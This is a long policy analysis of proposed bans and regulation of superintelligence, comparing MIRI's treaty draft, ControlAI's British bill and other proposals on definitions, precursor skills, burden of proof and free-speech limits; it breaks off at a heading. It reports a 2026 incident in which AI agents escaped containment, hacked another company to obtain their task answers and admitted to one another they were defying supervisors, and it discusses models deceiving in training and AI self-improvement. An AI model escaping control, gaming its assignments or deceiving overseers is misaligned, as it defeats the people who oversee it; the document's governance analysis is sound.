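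Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who debated Ball, argues that a ban would give up much less than its critics suggest. He says controllable tools could find new drugs and prevent over a million road deaths a year, and he would rather have safe superintelligence in 20 years than a dangerous one in three. Aguirre makes a similar case for Tool AI. Training AlphaFold took so little computation that MIRI's draft would allow a company to do it without permission.

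Bostrom agrees that waiting would do less harm if medicine could greatly reduce mortality without AGI. The disagreement is partly about whether narrow AI tools can do that, which nobody knows. If they can't, people who are old or seriously ill now would suffer most of the harm from a ban, because a cure in 20 years would come too late for them.

### Regulating companies or uses instead

Some opponents of a ban think it targets the wrong thing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, argues for restricting applications that harm people and leaving AI development alone. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think regulation should focus mainly on the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than on uses or models.

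One objection to relying on use-based rules is that a model may learn to deceive people during training, and its users have little chance of noticing. Such rules can also be burdensome. Under a bill that Texas considered in 2025, an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm helped determine who saw the advertisement.

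Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against model-based rules with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that beat many larger models at programming and mathematics. Its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations at which California's vetoed bill would have applied. They also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a powerful training method, an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or dozens of small models could work together on something that none could do alone.

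One example of a trigger for entity-based regulation is a company spending $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planning to in the current one. A law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. A company probably couldn't avoid the trigger by splitting itself up, since courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one.

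The company with 10,000 H100s might avoid regulation even if it went ahead with the training run that MIRI would forbid. At 2025 prices its chips cost a little over $300 million, so it would come under the regulator's oversight only if it spent almost $700 million on everything else.

Ball and Ramakrishnan set out a range of possible requirements for AI companies without endorsing any of them. Under the lightest, a company would regularly disclose any dangerous abilities it had found in its models and how it had tested for them. It would also report major decisions between these regular disclosures, which avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site, constant inspections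 and security clearances for staff.

Entity-based regulation could be part of a ban or an alternative to one. The nuclear version could serve as the licensed layer, much like the charters in the Sanders and Casar bill. It would also cover theft and sabotage, which a compute cap does not. The disclosure version is an alternative, because a company that reported everything could go on to build superintelligence. Neither version sets a point at which a company must stop, so a ban would still need its own limit on what companies may build.

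Defenders of a ban reply that good management is not enough if nobody knows how to control the product. Scher and colleagues say that regulators know no better than companies how to align advanced AI. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot protect the country from a superintelligence built elsewhere. Rules for large companies in one country have the same weakness.

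Small companies may eventually matter too. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as MIRI estimates, a model that needs $1 billion of compute today will need about $12 million worth in four years. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules may then be inadequate and say they have no very good answer to this problem. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such limits would work without close cooperation between countries. MIRI would say that governments should therefore prevent the models from being trained.

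### Building defenses and adapting

Ball expects society to adapt to AI as it has to other technologies. He says people shown today's generative AI five years earlier would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering as a job. He would protect the points where a digital threat becomes physical. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check that customers are not assembling a dangerous virus. Standards for AI models would follow over a decade or more, as people learned from experience and courts dealt with the harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also use advanced AI to strengthen critical infrastructure, which is harder if a ban stops AI development.

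Scher and colleagues doubt that defense can always keep up. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop. Even where defense wins in the end, attackers may have an advantage for a while. For example, AI could become able to break into power grids and hospitals before anyone had used it to secure them all. Tegmark adds that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars because people survived them, but nobody wants to regulate hydrogen bombs that way.

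Ball answers that AI companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark points out that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, did not know what it would do. Waiting until release to act may also be too late, since the agents that went onto the internet in 2026 were still being tested. Ball's defenses are useful with or without a ban, but they protect against misuse better than against a system that works around them.

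### If everyone agreed on a 10% risk

Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark thinks the chance of people losing control of superintelligence would be above 90% if it remained unregulated. MIRI says that even a 10% chance would justify its agreement.

If people agreed that the chance of extinction was 10%, Castro could no longer call the danger speculative. Relying on adaptation alone would also fail, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. The case for regulating companies would still be useful for deciding whom to regulate, but requiring disclosure would be far too weak.

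The argument from lost benefits would still partly hold. A 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the present rate. If waiting removed the risk completely, and superintelligence would otherwise have ended nearly all deaths at once, a halt would save lives on average only if it lasted less than about 13 years. MIRI's proposed halt of several decades would fail this test, though it could easily pass one that also counted future generations. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, well below 10%.

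One older objection assumes that the danger is real. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that sudden jumps in AI progress are especially risky because developers have less time to examine a system and correct it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, the pause could end in such a jump. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent that, but they require more control over researchers.

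The objection that a ban would concentrate power would hold up best. If a ban cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but created a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, people who thought the two equally bad would see no net benefit. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of tyranny. Enforcement might also have to be harsher if the risk of extinction were 10% than if extinction were certain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect countries to comply because building superintelligence would be suicide. They concede that a reckless government might try to build it if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and odds of 90 to 10 are not very different.

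## What exactly would be forbidden

Harsh enforcement is hard to justify unless people can tell in advance what is illegal. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British bill, would punish the development of superintelligence with up to life in prison. The proposals differ on which projects would be illegal.

### Five definitions of superintelligence

ControlAI itself has used at least three definitions of superintelligence. Its 2025 briefs define it by comparing the AI with people, while its bill and its proposed *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* define it by the damage it could do.

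| Text | Superintelligence is an AI that ... |
|---|---|
| ControlAI's general brief | surpasses human intelligence in general tasks |
| ControlAI's British bill | can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police |
| ControlAI's amendment | can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
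| MIRI's draft | has enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or easily could after modification; or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |

Once a model exists, an inspector can at least try to compare it with people by giving both the same tasks. But ControlAI's brief doesn't specify which people or which tasks. A model might hack better than almost any human expert and still make mistakes that a careful clerk would not, so two honest inspectors could disagree about how it compares with people.

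Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold, since an AI only has to match people. Sanders announced the ban on the day OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the bill would treat a product already on sale as superintelligence, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction. In the introduction to MIRI's paper, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly than in their treaty text, as substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. A system would fall outside that definition if people still beat it at one task.

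Experts could only infer that a model is able to destroy humanity from separate tests of hacking, deception and weapons design, and the developer could dispute the inference. The definition in ControlAI's British bill is easier to meet, and perhaps too easy. A prosecutor could argue that a 2026 model with expert hacking skills can "circumvent" the police and so damage national security, though few people would call that model superintelligent.

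Before training starts there is no system to test, and an inspector can't use any of the five definitions to determine what a planned run will produce. This matters less for MIRI's draft, which relies on compute limits and research restrictions and uses its definition mainly to explain their purpose. Aguirre's plan also sets a numerical limit and bans whatever exceeds it. Under ControlAI's brief and the American bill, developers have to obey the definition itself.

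### The trouble with banning an outcome

Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, objects to bans on whatever AI "could lead to human extinction". Only extinction would conclusively prove that a company had broken such a rule, and nobody would be left to enforce it. Until then, the company can argue that its system doesn't meet the definition, and a court will struggle to show otherwise.

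Companies could also follow the letter of a ban while defeating its purpose. Hernandez compares this to tax avoidance, in which a multinational stays just within the law, has audited books to prove it, and still does perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. An AI company's lawyers could similarly look for vague wording in a ban. The company would then complete every required assessment, call its project a research assistant and keep building it.

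Hernandez thinks a ban would probably copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them. The Act relies mainly on fines, and a company that expects to earn enough from a forbidden system can treat a fine as a business expense.

TsviBT asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024) whether vagueness is a problem, since courts apply vague definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court mistaking manslaughter for murder, but might not survive a similar mistake about superintelligence.

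ControlAI's draft law for Britain would make it a crime to work on superintelligence intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of producing it, even if the work never succeeded. A developer could not use the expected benefits or a voluntary safety code as a defence. The offence would work well against a company that names superintelligence as its goal, but prosecutors would need other evidence against one that says it is building an office assistant. The draft would help prosecutors by presuming a substantial risk once the company's work has made an AI materially better at certain dangerous skills.

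### Banning the steps on the way

Hernandez wants the law to ban precursors, such as those skills, instead of the outcome. Her model is nuclear control, where inspectors look for set quantities of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, without having to define a weapon that could end humanity. For AI, she suggests precursors such as the ability to replicate without help or to deceive people systematically. A developer would be liable as soon as its system crossed the threshold, regardless of intent and even before anyone was harmed.

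ControlAI's British draft divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants". The main resource is compute, which the government would monitor through the companies that supply it. The skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, and they count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for instance by filtering the training data. An accelerant is a technical goal that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and bans it outright.

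Precursors to superintelligence are easier to recognize than superintelligence itself, but they also appear in harmless work. A compute cap stops a large medical model as well as a dangerous one, and compute predicts danger less well as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues hope their research restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

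Skills are harder still to separate from ordinary progress. A security company that trains a model to find flaws in its customers' networks improves the same skill that an attacker would use. The British draft also requires developers to manage abilities that could carry over into a forbidden skill. General programming is a likely example, because a model that writes better software will probably also write better attacks. To limit the burden on legitimate work, the draft requires precautions in proportion to the risk. At least every six months, the government would have to review its reasons for believing that the rules restrict no more than necessary.

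During a safety exercise in 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, Axios reported. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A regulator could have used those messages to prove a breach of ControlAI's rule against breakout, even though the escape had killed no one. But a rule that punished every escape would discourage companies from running such exercises or admitting what happened in them. The British draft therefore calls for a scheme that would let developers report accidents without fear of prosecution, provided they had taken the required precautions.

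### When a legal proxy fails

A precursor is a measurable proxy for what the law is meant to prevent. Most laws tolerate some mismatch between the two. LawAI gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit, which is easier to enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. Governance misspecification occurs when the mismatch is so large that the rule no longer serves its purpose. A rule is underinclusive if it misses conduct it should cover and overinclusive if it covers conduct it should allow.

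The Audio Home Recording Act, an American copyright law of 1992, became almost useless in this way. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, so it made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties as part of the price. The Act applied to devices that could copy "digital musical recordings", but its definition of those excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A federal court later ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its music from a hard drive. The court recognized that any manufacturer could escape the law by passing the music through a computer first.

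A list of AI precursors written in 2026 could leave a similar gap if developers found an unlisted route to superintelligence. ControlAI's draft lets ministers add skills and accelerants with Parliament's approval, but ministers would have to notice the new route in time.

### AIs that improve other AIs

ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs has the opposite problem, because it may now cover most of what AI companies do. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

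The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that code has nothing to do with training models and an engineer may decide what to build but have Claude write all the code. The second is closer to what the ban targets, but Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, so it could be far off.

ControlAI's general brief says that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". The rule has no minimum, so Anthropic would have breached it in February, even allowing for a large error. It also makes no exception for work that people supervise. Elsewhere the brief uses a much narrower term, "autonomous self-improvement". Anthropic could answer that charge by saying that its staff supervised the work.

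The British draft draws the line between these two. It bans automated research only where the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. It would be legal for Claude to propose a new training method, get an engineer's approval for the plan, then write the code and run the experiment. If Claude then chose and ran three more experiments over the weekend, and the engineer read the results on Monday, those experiments would be banned because nobody had approved them beforehand. Anthropic says that people supervised Claude's work but not when they approved it, so the 26% could include both legal and banned work.

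A company can also break this rule before its AI has improved anything, because the draft bans intentional work towards automated research. That could cover some of the companies raising hundreds of millions to pursue self-improving software, which are described in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026).

The approval test leaves room for people and AIs to do research together. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) recommends such collaboration, from the first ideas to the experiments, as a safer and more achievable goal than AI that improves itself. The general brief would forbid it. But the British draft barely specifies how good the approval must be. Its definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Its definition of automated research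 has no such wording, so an engineer who approved 200 plans a day without understanding them might pass the test. Hernandez's worry about compliance in form would then apply to a precursor ban too.

If a regulator punished Anthropic under the general brief, for instance by deleting its models, it would have to treat other companies that use AI to write their code the same way, which would shut down much of the industry. If it was unwilling to do that, it would have to choose whom to punish. LawAI describes the same problem with the main American law against hacking, which, read literally, makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service. A court that narrowed the law warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

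The British draft gives the government some milder options. The Home Secretary could authorize inspectors to demand access to Claude and test it without Anthropic watching, if there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. The Home Secretary could also suspend particular work if he or she reasonably believed it was unlawful and risked contributing to superintelligence. An emergency order could be made without a breach if a dangerous skill appeared to be approaching a level that threatened national security. The order could last six months and be renewed. None of these powers would apply to research Anthropic carried out wholly in the United States.

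### Too costly or too weak

When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* in 2024, one reader commented that the ban on AIs improving AIs addressed few dangers that the plan's other conditions missed. The reader also thought the ban would be too unpopular to pass, or too weak to be useful if ControlAI softened it. The reader preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three conditions and relied more on reacting to problems.

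ControlAI answered that the full plan limits the rule to "found systems", which are AIs found by a computer through mathematical optimization rather than written by people. The rule would therefore leave most harmless software alone and affect only a very small part of AI activity. The reader pointed out that training a language model is a form of mathematical optimization, so the definition seemed to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

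The reader was right about the burden. The definition spares a programmer's ordinary tools but includes the models that AI companies now use to write their code. The claim that the rule adds little protection is less convincing. Scher and colleagues fear that automated research could produce more efficient algorithms, which could defeat a compute cap even if every developer obeyed it. The other three prohibitions would not prevent that, because an AI could do the research without escaping, lacking a safety case or being superintelligent.

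In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) gives a different reason to doubt the rule's value. An AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including any that resulted from the improvement, much as people do. Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most forecasts assume and that regulators should focus more on other risks. The argument is strongest for an AI that acts on its own wishes and weaker when a company tells an obedient model to design its successor.

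The wording would matter more in a treaty. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States give China equal access to the world's supply of AI chips if China agrees to ban recursive self-improvement. Under ControlAI's broad wording, companies in both countries would have to give up tools they use every day. Under the approval test, the United States would give up its hardware advantage, and China's compliance could depend on whether a Chinese engineer approved a plan before or after the experiment.

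## Who has to prove what at each level

Even a clear definition leaves room for dispute about whether a particular model meets it. To settle such disputes, a law has to specify who must bring evidence, what the evidence must show, how convincing it must be, and what happens if nobody can show anything.

The answer to the last question can change while the others stay the same, as it did between MIRI's two 2025 drafts. An overworked agency could have let runs through under the September draft but would delay them under the November one.

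The table lists the answers to the four questions for ControlAI's regulator, MIRI's draft, Aguirre's plan and the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues. Quoted words come from the proposals.

| Layer | Proposal | Who must bring evidence | What they must show | How strongly | If nobody can show anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | ControlAI | Developer | The AI won't use dangerous abilities | A "robust" argument | The model is illegal |
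| Free | MIRI | A government that wants an inspection | Dangerous AI work is going on | "Credible information" | Work continues |
| Free | Aguirre | Anyone harmed | The company was at fault and caused the harm | More likely than not | The company pays nothing |
| Free | Conditional treaty | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Work continues |
| Licensed | ControlAI | Developer | It has plans for reducing risk and a safety case | "Robust", for the safety case | No licence |
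| Licensed | MIRI | The company's government | The code, data and size of the run follow the rules | Enough to satisfy an American and a Chinese inspector | No run |
| Licensed | Aguirre | Developer | The risk of major harm is below an authorized level | A guarantee, for AI strong in all three properties | No release |
| Licensed | Conditional treaty | Public testers, and the developer if they ask for a safety case | The model poses no unacceptable risk | The institutes "should be convinced" | The run stops |
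| Banned | ControlAI | Regulator | The AI surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Not stated | Still illegal unless it has a safety case |
| Banned | MIRI | Whoever wants an exemption | The activity is safe | The CTB's head agrees and neither country vetoes | The ban holds |
| Banned | Aguirre | Whoever wants a higher cap | Larger systems are safe | Close to mathematical proof | The ban holds |
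| Banned | Conditional treaty | No banned class | | | |
| Halt | ControlAI | Regulator's board | Not stated | Not stated | The board decides |
| Halt | MIRI | CTB | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviors | Monitoring "indicates" them | The run continues |
| Halt | Aguirre | Whoever asks a judge for an order | The work is "clearly in the danger zone" | It "arguably" poses a public risk | Work continues |
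| Halt | Conditional treaty | Safety institutes | The risk is unacceptable | They "determine" that it is | The run continues |

ControlAI's rule for free work is stricter on paper than in practice, since the regulator may never hear of a small model.

All four designs are vague about how strong the evidence must be. Two honest officials could read the same test results and disagree about whether a safety case was "robust" or a behavior "worrisome". Aguirre's guarantee comes closest to a usable standard because it includes a probability of failure, but he lets national authorities set the acceptable level.

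### How much risk a benefit can justify

A simple rule gives an idea of how strict the standard should be. Let *B* be the benefit of permitting a training run, *L* the loss if it ends in disaster, and *p* the chance of disaster. Permission pays on average only if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means

*p* < *B*/*L*

This assumes that people get the benefit whether or not the disaster happens. If they get it only when the disaster doesn't happen, the limit is *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *B*.

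Suppose the invented company's new model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, and the disaster would be a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. The run is worth permitting only if the chance of such an attack is below 1%. Some experts put the chance at 0.1% and others at 5%, and no available test can show who is right. Permitting the run would bring an expected net gain of $9 billion if the chance is 0.1%, but an expected net loss of $40 billion if it is 5%.

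The burden of proof alone decides whether the run happens, because the company can't show that the chance is below 1% and the authority can't show that it is above 1%. With the same model, experts and tests, the run won't happen if the burden is on the company, but will go ahead if it is on the authority.

The same figures are a reason to put the burden of proof on the company, since wrongly refusing the run costs $9 billion and wrongly permitting it costs $40 billion. A regulator who thought both groups of experts equally likely to be right should refuse, and should permit the run only if at least about 82% confident in the optimists. A standard of "more likely than not" would therefore be too weak, even with the burden on the company. If the worst possible attack cost only $100 billion, the limit would rise to 10%. Both groups would then favor permission, so it wouldn't matter who had the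 burden.

### When the possible loss is enormous

With a large enough *L*, the rule seems to forbid everything. If each life counts for $10 million, the deaths of 8.3 billion people are a loss of $83,000 trillion. The rule would then allow a model worth $10 billion only if its chance of causing extinction were below about one in 8 million. A developer would need around 25 million trials without a failure to show by experiment alone that failures are that rare. Counting future generations lowers the limit further. Eventually the rule forbids both a spelling checker and the ban itself, which could start a war, because nobody can prove that either has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

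One reply is that refusing permission carries risks too, so *p* should be the amount by which permission raises the chance of disaster. For a spelling checker, that amount is practically zero. A model that helps to design vaccines might even lower the chance of extinction, and a large *L* would then be a reason to permit it. This answers the objection in principle but makes the rule harder to apply to advanced AI. People such as Ball and Bostrom, who think a ban could lead to permanent tyranny, would say that refusing is sometimes more dangerous than permitting.

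Regulators can also limit the rule to systems with a plausible route to catastrophe, as MIRI tries to do by leaving training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. This works only if they draw the boundary in the right place.

If people can build AGI later, as Aguirre argues, a refusal only postpones most of the benefits. This also makes *B* smaller and so lowers the permitted risk still further, but it makes a strict rule seem less absurd.

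Other industries with large possible losses tolerate a stated amount of risk. The American nuclear regulator's goal is that each reactor's risk of core damage be no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met that goal, about one core would be damaged per century on average.

Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of extinction, so their case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an almost infinite loss. At that level of risk, the benefits of going ahead would have to exceed a tenth of the value of everyone alive. However, the 10% estimate covers AI development as a whole. A single training run adds much less risk, especially if it is far smaller than today's largest. The figure therefore better supports placing the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence than on a hospital with a medium-sized model.

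### MIRI's presumption about large runs

Under Article II of MIRI's draft, AI development that exceeds the training limits without the CTB's authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove the developer's intentions, which would be difficult because a developer that breaks a training limit will rarely admit to building superintelligence.

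An inspector who finds an unauthorized run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP therefore only has to count the operations. The company may have wanted to design proteins, but the draft gives it no way to rebut the assumption. It was supposed to ask for an exemption before it started. The draft is less clear about whether the assumption covers an unapproved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, because Article IV contains limits on size as well as rules about permission.

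Aguirre's liability rules also presume danger, but a developer can rebut the presumption with an approved safety case. Adding a similar right to MIRI's draft would be fairer to the protein designers, but it would also bring back the arguments about purpose that a numerical limit is meant to avoid.

The presumption could have its most serious effect under Article XII, which lets a country sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. The country needs "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the agreement with work aimed at superintelligence. Because Article II presumes that an oversized run has that aim, credible evidence of the run is enough.

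The attack must also be necessary and proportionate, which should protect a laboratory that only forgot to apply for an exemption. But the attacking country makes that judgment, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. A government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, and Scher and colleagues hope that other countries will wait for a ruling. The Council acts by consensus, so if the United States or China carried out an unjustified attack, that country could probably block any finding against itself.

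The draft also counts broken chips as working until the CTB has arranged for someone to certify their destruction. If the CTB can't get enough assurance that a group of chips isn't being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off.

### How the burden moves once training starts

An inspector from either country who has doubts about a run in MIRI's middle band can stop it before it starts, without showing that it is dangerous. Even if the CTB has created a presumption of approval, nothing in the text requires the inspectors to follow it.

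Once a run has started, uncertainty favors the company. The draft doesn't say that inspectors can withdraw their approval. To stop the run, the CTB must find "worrisome" capabilities or behaviors and order a pause. Article III also gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the CTB's decisions, with no exception for pause orders. Read literally, this lets the United States or China cancel a pause on a run by one of its own companies.

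Suppose the half-trained model breaks into a test network in three of 50 attempts. China is alarmed, but the United States thinks the testers gave too many hints. If a smaller trial model had produced this result before the run, the Chinese inspector could have refused permission. Now that training has begun, China's objection alone can't stop it. The CTB orders a pause, but a veto from the United States is enough to keep the run going.

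If neither country vetoes the pause, the burden of proof moves back to the company, and the run must wait until the CTB considers it safe to continue. Either country could veto that CTB decision too, which would prolong the pause. The company would also have the burden if it had started an oversized run without permission. Its government would have to halt the run, which could resume only with the CTB's approval.

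Scher and colleagues may have been thinking mainly of slower decisions, such as changes to the training limits. But they write that the CTB's decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", which suggests they wanted a broad veto. They could close the gap by letting a pause stand unless both countries voted to lift it.

Inspectors could also avoid the problem under the existing text by approving only the first tenth of the training and requiring a new application for each further tenth. The company would then bear the burden of proof throughout, but a rival country would have ten chances to block the run.

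### Drugs, reactors and ordinary products

Companies can sell most products without permission. A customer who falls off a new ladder has to show that the ladder was defective and caused the injury. But a drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective.

The US Food and Drug Administration works under both systems. Manufacturers have to prove that a new drug is safe, but under a 1994 law the agency has to prove that a dietary supplement is unsafe. It proposed limits on the stimulant ephedra in 1997 but did not ban it in supplements until 2004, after reports had linked it to more than a hundred deaths. If manufacturers had had to prove safety, ephedra supplements might never have gone on sale, but many harmless supplements would probably have been too expensive to test.

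*Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Mark and Scher, uses drug approval, aviation and nuclear power as models for regulating AI. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft. An aircraft maker needs one certificate for its design and another to manufacture copies. A nuclear company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. An AI law could likewise require one approval before training and another before release, so that a developer would know of any objection before spending most of its money.

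*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends reaching such a system gradually. At first, companies would only notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. If the regulator could not get enough assurance about safety, the run would not take place. The paper argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, since companies already plan large runs carefully. That is plausible for the assessment itself but less so for the approval stage, where a company could have thousands of chips sitting idle while it waits for an answer.

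A common reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know more about their models than any regulator does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals, including safety cases and markets where companies must buy compliance services from private regulators. The paper also gives a mathematical result on which rules regulators could enforce in this way, and finds that the other rules force regulators to accept trade-offs. But a developer's knowledge is useful only if the developer shares it, and a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model has a reason to withhold bad news.

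The comparison with drugs and reactors also makes AI safety look easier to prove than it is. A drug company can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who didn't, and a nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of an accident from how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no equally reliable way to show that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", ideally by proving that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can prove this yet, and suggest that regulators may have to rely on broader risk assessments.

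Ordinary product law has the opposite weakness, because it can require evidence that victims cannot get. For example, trading agents from three AI companies might crash a market by reacting to one another, although each would have been harmless alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that developers would probably escape liability for various harms of this kind, because it would be so hard to show who caused them. Even under Aguirre's strict liability, the victims would have to show that a company's agent helped cause the crash.

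### Free speech and the burden on the government

In the United States, the First Amendment may not allow a licensing law to leave the whole burden of proof with developers. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that make people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher think an AI licence could count as one.

Their argument depends on which parts of an AI system are speech. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write as readable text and discuss with one another. They think a model's parameters are probably not speech, because parameters are instructions to a machine. Text a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech, so a licence to release the model could restrict what its users say.

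They draw partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be speech, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The case set no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

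When a licence does restrict speech, courts require safeguards. The law must state clearly when officials will grant or refuse a licence, officials must decide promptly, and the applicant must be able to go to court. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the government must also justify any refusal.

Moving the burden of proof from the company to the government could reverse the result in the example of the $1 trillion cyberattack. A regulator with ControlAI's powers would refuse the licence because the company can't show that the chance of an attack is below 1%. If the company sued and the government had to show that the model was too dangerous, the government would lose, because it can't show that the chance is above 1%.

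Careful drafting might avoid this. The law could require every applicant to submit certain tests and a safety case, and make a missing or faulty safety case a ground for refusal. In court, the government would then have to prove that the safety case was faulty, which is much easier than proving the model is dangerous. A judge might accept this as a clear standard, or might see it as a way around the safeguard.

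The government might not need the safeguards if its rule ignored the content of speech. The Supreme Court did not require them in 2002, when it upheld Chicago's permits for large events in parks. A rule that ignores content only has to be substantially related to an important public interest. A compute cap would probably be such a rule, since it limits operations regardless of what the model will say. A test for whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content. Such a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

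Mark and Scher think some AI rules could pass even this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to show that either organization was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

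Outright bans are harder to defend than licences. If AI development is protected speech, a ban could come close to the kind of censorship that courts almost never allow. To stop a publication in advance, the government has to show that publishing it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. MIRI's ban on publishing certain research would probably face this test. Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as the atomic bomb had.

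The rule that lets a Chinese inspector block an American company's training run might also fail in an American court. MIRI's draft has few criteria for inspectors, no deadline for them and no mention of an appeal to a judge. A treaty would not solve this, because it can't override the Constitution. The government would have to persuade the court that training a model is not speech, or that the rule has nothing to do with content.

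Legal writers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny. Those bans concern a finished model's output, whereas a limit on training is further removed from speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that a model's output isn't speech because the model doesn't intend to express anything. If they are right, the government would not have to justify refusing a license under the First Amendment.

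Courts have often upheld rules on software without settling the question. They have allowed the government to prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions, and to restrict code that helps people make untraceable guns. MIRI introduced Mark and Scher's paper on its website, under the title *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), as a starting point for future work because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

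The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 without a licensing law. It had first tried and failed to persuade the company to delay their release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Transformer and the Center for American Progress both regard the result as licensing in practice. Under a licensing law with the safeguards that Mark and Scher describe, the government would have to tell a company beforehand what it must show, give it a prompt answer and let it challenge a refusal in court.

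## When a permitted training run produces a dangerous system

A company can comply with every condition of its licence and still train a dangerous model. This becomes more likely the longer a compute cap stays the same, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount of computation.

### How a fixed cap loosens

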